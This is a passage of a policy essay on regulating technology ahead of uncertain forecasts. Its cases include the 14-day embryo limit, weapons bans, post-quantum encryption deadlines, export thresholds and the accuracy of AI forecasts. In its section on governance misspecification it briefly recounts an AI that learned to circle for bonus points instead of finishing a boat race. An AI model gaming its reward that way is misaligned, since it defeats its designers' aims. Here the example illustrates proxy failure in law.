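On November 9, 1983, the sixteen members of the Warnock committee chose the primitive streak as the stopping point for embryo research (Franklin, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, 2019). The streak is a groove that appears in the embryo at about day 14 and shows where the body will form. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so the streak is the first sign of a single individual. An embryo of that age also cannot feel pain. The committee did not think that an embryo suddenly acquired moral status on day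 14 (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025).

Warnock wanted the limit to be a number of days because a law has to be easy to apply. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14." The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set the limit at 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Breaking it is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

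At the time, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond five or six days. The committee set its limit more than a week past that point, and it did not need to forecast when scientists would reach it. Its reasons concerned the embryo, so better laboratory methods could not make the limit obsolete the way faster chips made the limits on computer exports obsolete.

### What happened when scientists reached day 14?

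In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days. A review by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, found no study anywhere that had gone past day 14, even though a few countries might allow it.

Scientists soon began asking for more time. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018) made an early case for doubling the limit. From around day 28, researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations, but they know little about the two weeks before that, when the organs begin to form. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped prohibiting research past day 14 and instead recommended public discussion and case-by-case review. The Dutch Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023.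 A year later the HFEA, which licenses British embryo research, asked the government to extend the limit.

On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days. The two days beyond 28 would let researchers see more of the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Each project would have to justify its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce. Parliament has not changed the law, so the 14-day limit still applies.

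Some people who accept embryo research think extending the 14-day limit would be premature. Scientists have been able to study the second week of development only since 2016, and nobody knows how closely an embryo in a dish would resemble one in the womb after day 14. In 2017 the council itself saw little reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments.

### Embryo models outside the law

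The 1990 act covered embryos made by fertilizing an egg, because its drafters knew of no other practical way to make one. The first surprise was cloning. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the act did not cover an embryo made by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg, so Parliament rushed through a ban on placing cloned embryos in the womb. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, reasoning that Parliament would have wanted to include such embryos.

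Embryo models made from stem cells are a harder case. Since the late 2010s, researchers have grown stem cells into clusters that imitate parts of an embryo, without using an egg or sperm. Some of these models resemble parts of an embryo 18 to 21 days old, although they generally lack the region where the brain develops and the tissues needed for implantation. Lawyers generally think the models fall outside the act's definition of an embryo. Britain has no specific law on them, only a voluntary code of practice from 2024.

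The 14-day limit would be hard to apply to stem-cell-based embryo models. It counts days from an embryo's creation, but a model can skip early stages and may reach the equivalent of day 14 after a week or so in the dish. A limit based on what the model has developed would fit better, though scientists and ethicists would first have to agree on which features matter. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents one framework, proposed by Naomi Moris and colleagues.

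The models have also helped people who want to keep the limit, because scientists can study some of the forbidden period with models instead of embryos. But scientists still need real embryos to check whether a model is accurate.

### A trusted limit or an easy one?

*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, calls the fourteen-day rule a notable success because it was clear, stayed the same for decades, and earned public trust. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is much more critical in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argues that the rule had little if any effect on scientists when Parliament passed it, and that they began asking for an extension once it started to affect their work. She suspects it was only ever a symbol of what the public would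 accept.

Smajdor is right that scientists gave up almost nothing by obeying the rule for its first 26 years, so their obedience in that period is weak evidence that it could restrain them. The ten years since 2016 are a better test, and so far scientists have kept to the limit.

But her argument leaves out what might have happened without the limit. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990, with the 14-day limit on offer, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. Scientists had campaigned hard in between, so the limit was not the only reason for the change. Still, it probably helped persuade some members that they could permit research in the first two weeks without permitting everything.

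An extension could reduce that trust somewhat. People who feared in 1990 that scientists would keep asking for more can now point to the request for 30 days. Supporters answer that the limit gave society time to think before going further, and that they would want a public review at that point. In a 2017 YouGov poll, 48 percent of Britons favored an extension to 28 days, 19 percent wanted to keep the limit and 10 percent wanted to ban the research.

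### Bombs from balloons and blinding lasers

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new craft for five years. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to make it temporary. He argued that balloons drifted with the wind, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike, but that later aircraft might strike accurately and shorten battles.

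The ban expired in 1905, after the Wright brothers had flown. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia, among others, did not sign. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities. As intended, Crozier's sunset clause made governments decide again once they knew more about aircraft, but by then several of them expected to need bombers.

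The ban on blinding lasers has lasted much longer. Negotiators in Vienna adopted it in October 1995 as a protocol to a treaty on conventional weapons, after years of lobbying by Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It relied far less on forecasting than the limit on embryo research did, because the weapons nearly existed. The US Army was about to produce the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could disable enemy sights and damage the eyes of anyone looking through them. The Pentagon canceled it the month the ban was adopted. A Chinese state company was already advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, that it said could injure eyes two to three kilometers away.

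The protocol bans the use and sale of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, attack optical equipment, shoot down drones and dazzle people temporarily, even if someone loses their sight as a side effect. More than 100 countries have joined, and no army is publicly known to have used a weapon built to blind people on a large scale.

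The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers required armies to give up much less than renouncing bombers would have. A soldier who can blind an enemy at two kilometers can usually shoot him instead, and the protocol let armies keep the lasers they valued most. But these exceptions make the ban harder to enforce, because a laser for attacking gun sights can be nearly the same device as one for attacking eyes. A laser's legality may therefore depend on what its designers intended, which inspectors would find difficult to prove.

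### Why change encryption before anyone can break it?

Computers usually agree on a secret key using RSA or elliptic curves, public-key methods that rely on mathematical problems ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both kinds of problem quickly, but nobody has built one.

A spy does not have to wait for the machine to start collecting. He can record encrypted messages today, along with the public exchange that set up their secret key, and decrypt them when a quantum computer becomes available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the danger as a simple sum. Data are at risk if

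years until the switch + years the data must stay secret > years until the machine exists

Suppose an agency in 2026 plans to switch to new encryption at the end of 2030, and its files must stay secret for 25 years. The last messages it sends with the old encryption are safe only if nobody has a machine that can break it before about 2055, roughly 29 years away. Switching doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded, so every year of delay adds another year of exposed files.

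### How large a machine would it take?

Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers must combine many physical ones to get a single reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking the standard 2,048-bit version of RSA encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney cut the figure to under one million while assuming the same quality of hardware. His design uses about 1,400 reliable qubits for the calculation and saves space by doing approximate arithmetic and packing idle qubits more tightly. The estimate fell 20-fold in six years, which is equivalent to halving about every 17 months.

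Gidney wrote that he could not plausibly claim 100,000 qubits would be enough under those assumptions. Within a year, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) proposed a design with about that many, but assumed that each qubit could connect to more distant ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such a machine harder to build than a larger, simpler one, which it estimates could break a common elliptic curve with half a million qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the lowest figures in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, for a machine that would use atoms held in place by lasers. Most of them work for Oratomic, a company with an interest in such machines.

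| Estimate | What it would break | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies*, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 500,000 | Tens of minutes |
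| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days |

These designs exist only on paper. According to Cain and colleagues, physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once but have run error-corrected calculations on only about 500. The estimates also assume different hardware, so the requirement has fallen less steadily than it appears to in the table. Even so, anyone who planned in 2019 for a 20-million-qubit machine was relying on an estimate that was too high.

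### Are the deadlines worth the cost?

In 2022 the White House set a goal of moving most federal systems by 2035 to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024. That November it proposed discouraging the old methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035.

In an executive order of June 22, 2026, President Trump moved up the deadlines for the most important civilian systems (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies must use the new methods for setting up secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or software update, by the end of 2031. The order also requires officials to propose a rule that would hold many contractors to the 2030 deadline.

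Work on the switch to post-quantum encryption has begun. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) describes advice on which sensitive systems to convert first. *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government's property and purchasing agency has started running the new encryption on employees' identity cards.

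The 2030 deadline makes sense even if the machine arrives much later. For the agency whose files must stay secret for 25 years, switching in 2030 instead of 2035 protects five more years of messages, whether the machine arrives in 2036 or 2050. Replacing encryption across a government also takes many years, so officials who wait for proof that the machine exists will switch too late. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports NIST's dates because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

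The case for the 2031 deadline depends more on the forecast. A forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so recording signatures today doesn't help him. If the first such computer is built in 2050, most agencies could have waited. The main exceptions are agencies with devices, such as satellites, that will stay in use for decades and whose signature keys are hard to replace.

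In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding military and intelligence systems, and a faster schedule could raise that cost. The new methods have also had less testing than RSA. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many companies therefore use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both.

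If nobody ever builds a quantum computer that can break RSA, much of the money spent on replacing RSA will have been wasted. Agencies would still have some protection if someone found a mathematical shortcut for breaking it on ordinary computers. They would also have a list of the encryption they use, which can reveal forgotten weak methods like the export-grade keys that engineers left in place for fifteen years.

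### The 34-qubit export limit

In September 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export quantum computers with 34 or more qubits and sufficiently low error rates. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a license only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 two-qubit operations. The maximum error rate is higher for larger machines, because extra qubits can help correct errors, and machines with 2,000 or more qubits need a license whatever their error rate. Probably no machine on sale at the time met these conditions.

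Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada had adopted the same number. New Scientist reported in July 2024 that governments would not explain the science behind it. A plausible guess is that the number marks roughly where quantum computers become hard to simulate on ordinary ones. Simulating 34 perfect qubits exactly means storing 2^34 numbers, which takes about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A large server can hold that much, but each added qubit doubles the memory needed.

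If that is the reason, 34 qubits is a poor proxy for the danger to encryption, since even the smallest design by Cain and colleagues needs about 10,000 physical qubits. Officials may have had other military uses in mind, or may have wanted controls before the industry grew, when a license requirement would cost companies little. But companies and outside experts cannot tell when the limit should rise, because they do not know what it is for. The Commerce Department's 1990s limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers had the same problem, and department officials could not explain it to GAO.

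## How accurate are forecasts of technology?

The Stanford team forecast the spread of fast single computers fairly well in 1995, but officials in 2001 wrongly expected Itanium servers to become widespread. A few cases like these cannot show how often technology forecasts come true. Some researchers have tried to measure this by collecting old forecasts and checking each one. The success rates they found range from 14 to 89 percent, largely because they defined success differently.

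### Three attempts to keep score

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Eight experts later rated each forecast for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), on a five-point scale from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one. About 45 of the hundred passed, with an average rating of 2 or better. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts directly to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

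Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so we can't tell whether 45 percent was a good score.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) studied forecasts that gave a year for an event. A forecast passed if it was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so one made in 2000 for 2010 passed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did, even though they had more years of leeway.

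The most favorable result comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), which assessed 81 predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists in the US Army scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction was entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Eighty-one percent of the predictions were at least half true, and 89 percent pointed to research that was still active and promising.

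### Why the percentages don't compare

Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that armies would have a robot scout vehicle in 2020, and one army tested a working model in 2010. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct, because the vehicle existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because 2010 falls outside their window of 2014 to 2026. Albright's judges might have disagreed about whether a single test vehicle was enough.

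Measured accuracy also depends on which forecasts are scored and how they are worded. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to judge, which probably raised the score. They also turned "X may be possible if research goes well" into "X will be available," which probably lowered it. Both helped run the Army's research laboratory, which had a stake in showing that long-range forecasts are useful for planning research, but they were open about their method.

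Accuracy scores also depend on who grades the forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent of his own predictions were exactly right. The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions independently and gave him 7 percent. The two may have graded different lists, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

These scores don't account for technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious weakness of their study, and it matters a great deal for regulation. A list of forecasts about genetic testing could have scored well in 2010 without mentioning the consumer DNA databases that the genetic discrimination laws did not cover.

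### Which kinds of forecast hold up best?

People forecast at least four things about a technology: a physical trend such as the cost of computing, when a machine will first be able to do some task, when many people will use it, and how it will affect society.

Long-running physical trends seem to be the most predictable. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communications came true, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average mark of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armor. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes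 a related 2012 study for the Defense Department, which found that methods based on numerical trends predicted timing better than expert opinion.

This evidence is indirect because the studies mostly scored forecasts of inventions that depend on a trend, rather than forecasts of the trend itself. Some costs are also hard to predict. In 2022, forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

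The results of Fye and colleagues show that the date of a capability is harder to forecast. They found that events were as likely to come later than predicted as earlier, so a drafter cannot correct for error by moving every date in the same direction. They also found that forecasts in government documents took more interpretation to score but were about as accurate as others.

Forecasting when a technology will be widely used also requires guessing what people will want. The economist John Kay notes that the automated grocery stores on Kahn and Wiener's list are technically feasible, but shoppers don't want them. Driverless cars were late even though people wanted them. William Halal reported better results from his TechCast project, which asked experts when 30 percent of people or firms in industrialized countries would adopt a technology. He found that forecasts ten years ahead were typically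 off by no more than about three years. But he was scoring his own project, and expert opinion apparently decided whether adoption had reached 30 percent.

The social effects of technology look the least predictable. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specialists in a field were no better at predicting it than anyone else.

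No study has scored all four kinds of forecast by one standard, so the order of the middle two is uncertain. Forecasts of trends hold up best and forecasts of social effects worst, which is awkward for anyone writing a rule. Officials can often take the number in a threshold from a trend, but their reason for having the threshold is usually a social effect.

### The mathematics test of 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of math competition problems his group had helped create. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. Paid forecasters predicted that the best score would be 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, but it was 50.3 percent. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the forecasters had considered a score that high extremely unlikely.

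They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from high school to postgraduate level. They predicted a score of 57 percent, and the best model scored 68. But they somewhat overestimated progress in recognizing pictures altered to fool the software.

Steinhardt wondered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. He had paid another group, chosen for its good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. That group thought there was only about a one-in-four chance of beating 50.3 percent by then, but that score was reached in 2022. Steinhardt himself had found the original forecasts surprisingly bold.

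The 50.3 percent result came out on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. Test scores often jump when a company releases a new model, so a forecast for a single day can be much too high or much too low.

Forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2023 results for both tests fell well within the ranges that Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus had given. But the paid forecasters again gave almost no chance to the MMLU result. Steinhardt thinks practice helped him set his ranges, since most beginners do not realize how wide a 95 percent range has to be.

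### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger test from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters," generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the test's 172 questions were known.

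Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this and three other AI tests, experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

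The same people were much too hopeful about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about figures that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur.

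### How did the newest AI forecasts do?

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would change by the end of the year. The table shows results from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
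| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Too fast |

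The forecasters did best on test scores and worst on money and public opinion, which fits the older pattern. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating from medium to high for models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. They were mostly followers of an AI forecasting newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half.

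Part of the revenue error came from outdated data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, gives only $19.2 billion.

A forecast for 2026 has already had similar problems. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about AI that the blog published in January. By early March, the blog's forecast of the length of software tasks AI could handle already looked too low. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed wrong, though that case turned out to be more ambiguous. Because the review came five months before the end of the year, overly cautious predictions were easier to identify than overly bold ones, which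 still had time to come true.

Some bold predictions come true after their deadline. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, in which an investor-run publication grades its own forecasts, finds that the failed ones were wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2018 the publication predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war. It marked the prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

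### Have recent models beaten the trend?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until late 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published an extension of the faster trend, with a central estimate of 168 for mid-November and a 90 percent range of about 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored 174. This was 6 points above the central estimate, or about five months ahead of schedule, but roughly at the top of the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score notable but just one data point. Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, which moved the scores of strong models by about a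 point on average.

The speedup in late 2024 is a better example of the risk in extending trends. Extending the earlier, slower trend would have predicted a score of about 146 in November 2026, but OpenAI's o3 model passed that score in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no sign of the speedup in one of the four measures it examined, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

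High scores are also weak evidence of how useful a model is at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

### Why a drafter should ask for a range

A forecast that gives only a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecasters are, which an agency needs to know to plan a rule. Suppose forecasters tell an agency that a dangerous capability will probably arrive in 2030. If they see a 10% chance that it arrives by 2028 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2033, the agency could finish its rule in 2027 and plan a review for the early 2030s. If those dates are instead 2027 and 2045, the agency has to finish sooner, and it needs a rule that will do little harm if the capability doesn't appear until 2045.

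The agency can get a better range by asking many people and combining their answers. Picking out one reliable forecaster would be hard, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link in its tournament between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The agency should also check that everyone is starting from current figures. It should then widen the range, because a range calculated from a trend, like Epoch's 164 to 174, allows for ordinary scatter around the line but not for a change in the trend, like the one in late 2024.

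## When did rules written in advance work, and when did they backfire?

Forecast accuracy only partly explains why some rules worked and others did not. Carmakers missed the 1970 deadlines but still built much cleaner cars. The export limits failed even though the forecast for single computers was fairly good. The table lists the main cases and their results, which are partly a matter of judgment.

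| Rule | Aim | What people forecast | What arrived | Result | Who or what could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer export limits, 1996–2006 | Restrict | Which speeds would soon be too common to control | Single machines roughly as forecast, clusters much faster | Easy to get around by 2000 | The President, with a report to Congress |
| US encryption export limits, 1992–2000 | Restrict | Strong encryption would blind police and spies | Few unreadable wiretaps until after 2015, then many | Some delay, but weak encryption stayed in software for years | Officials, by regulation |
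| Illinois biometrics act, 2008 | Restrict | Shoppers would pay by fingerprint | Time clocks and photo tagging | Companies changed their behavior, but damages were excessive | Only the legislature |
| US departure checks, from 1996 | Mandate | A working system in two years | Face matching at airports two decades later | Decades late | Congress, though officials could choose the method |
| Bans on police face recognition, from 2019 | Restrict | Constant surveillance | Better software, and mass scanning in London | Some places loosened their bans, others kept them | Legislatures and city councils |
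| Driverless car permits, from 2011 | Enable | Cars with a licensed person in charge | Fleets of robotaxis | Little harm, and a useful power to suspend | State agencies |
| US genetic discrimination act, 2008 | Restrict | Cheap tests would predict common diseases | Cheap tests that predict modestly, and consumer DNA databases | Few complaints, lasting fears | Only Congress |
| US exhaust limits, 1970 | Mandate | 90 percent cuts by 1975–76 | Large cuts by 1975, the full ones from 1980 to 1994 | Much cleaner cars | The EPA for one year, then Congress |
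| US truck brake standard, 1975 | Mandate | Reliable anti-lock brakes | Devices that often failed | Backfired | The agency |
| California electric car quota, 1990 | Mandate | 10 percent of sales by 2003 | 10 percent in 2021 | Missed, but later helped electric carmakers | A state board |
| British 14-day embryo limit, 1990 | Restrict | No date | Embryos grown for 12 to 13 days in 2016, and embryo models | Scientists have obeyed it | Only Parliament |
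| Ban on bombing from balloons, 1899 | Restrict | Aircraft might become accurate | Bombing from airplanes by 1911 | Too few governments renewed it | Expired after five years |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Restrict | Armies would soon have them | Weapons close to production | No known large-scale use | Member countries, by agreement |
| US post-quantum deadlines, 2022–26 | Mandate | A quantum computer will break current encryption | No such machine yet | Too early to judge | The President |

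### Did it help to name a use instead of a measurement?

Rules about how a technology is used have mostly stayed useful longer than limits on how powerful it may be. Limits on computer speed and encryption key length went out of date within a few years. The ban on lasers designed to blind people still makes sense for today's lasers, and Illinois's biometric privacy act still applied when fingerprint scanning moved from store checkouts to employee time clocks.

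The British embryo limit is a counterexample, because it is a number and has lasted 36 years. Exhaust limits in grams per mile have also worked well. But those numbers measure fairly directly what lawmakers cared about, which was embryos' development and pollution. In 1996, computer speed mattered only as a proxy for something else. A numerical limit probably works better the closer its measurement is to the harm. Rules that name a use can also leave gaps. The genetic discrimination act names employers and health insurers, so it did not cover the consumer databases.

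*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) finds that the more precise a legal rule is, the more lawmakers gain by waiting before they write it. The export limits fit this finding. The 7,000 MTOPS limit required officials to know which computers would be common in 1997, so it made sense to set it late and for a short time. The laser ban required much less knowledge of the future.

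### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows a term from AI research to describe legal rules that fail because a proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. In an AI example from 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to drive in tight circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. A legal rule with a bad proxy can be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it should leave alone.

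The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes and imposed a royalty on digital copying equipment. But the act's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A federal appeals court therefore ruled that the act did not apply to the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from hard drives.

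The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had a smaller gap. It banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Soviet Union developed a missile that would come down before completing an orbit. In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban such missiles.

Broad wording has the opposite problem of covering too much. In 1998 Congress expected pirates to sell "black boxes" for decrypting films and music, and it banned any technology designed mainly for that purpose. Pirates used free software instead. The ban covered that software, but it also covered publishing computer code and linking to it, which led to a long dispute over free speech. The article treats this as a failure, which seems too harsh because a law that mentioned only boxes would have missed the tools pirates used.

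Rules written only for existing machines can still fit later ones badly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note, describes Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the act applied equally to the one-ton cars of the 1890s until Parliament lifted the restrictions in 1896. Many people have blamed the restrictions for Britain's slow start in carmaking, though the note does not test this claim.

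Companies also adjust to what a regulator measures, as Nvidia did when it designed chips just under the export limits. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that regulators usually respond by building a better metric, as if each failure were a separate technical problem. They expect the new metric to degrade too. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, stating a rule's purpose in its text, and reviewing the rule often. A stated purpose would have helped with the unexplained 34-qubit export limit.

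### Does quick revision help?

Quick revision seems to help only if the people revising a rule have better information than before. California could suspend Cruise's permits 22 days after a crash, while Illinois took 16 years to correct the damages provision in its biometrics act. But officials revised the computer export limits often, and the last revision relied on a bad forecast from the industry. The embryo limit has been among the hardest rules to change and among the most trusted.

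*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American efforts to update existing rules. Only five qualified as planned adaptation, in which a government commits in advance to reexamining a rule and pays for new evidence to use when it does. These five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Some of the other efforts changed rules without collecting evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration studied the effects of its safety rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust one. Six agencies or programs had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place.

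Their best example is the EPA's limit on particles in the air. Congress requires a review every five years and has funded research to inform the next one. The original standard counted all suspended particles. When studies found that small particles do the most harm, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometers across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. It changed what it measured as well as how much it allowed, which the Commerce Department did not do for computers until 2006. But the EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits.

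Agencies have reasons to avoid such reviews. They have little money for reviewing old rules, and companies are reluctant to spend heavily on complying with a rule that may soon change. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* reports that a 2016 conference made this problem one of its two main questions. In the cases that McCray and his coauthors found, the pressure to review a rule usually came from outside the agency. All five programs also separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. That separation might have prevented the mistake over the Itanium servers.

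A review clause can also cover the wrong part of a rule. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that officials could have revised the computing threshold but not lowered the cost threshold, so more models would have escaped the law as training got cheaper. A sunset clause at least forces governments to decide whether to renew a rule, but they may choose not to, as several did with the balloon ban.

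### False alarms, substitutes and irreversible harm

A rule that imposes little burden does little damage if the feared technology never arrives. The laser ban was a light burden, as was the embryo limit in its early years. But the exhaust limits were expensive to meet, and they were still among the most successful rules in the table. A light burden also doesn't make a rule effective. The genetic discrimination act may have prevented little discrimination, although it was also a light burden.

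The best explanation for why the export limits failed is that buyers had substitutes. They could get foreign encryption or link smaller computers into clusters. Carmakers, by contrast, could not sell new cars in the United States without meeting its exhaust limits.

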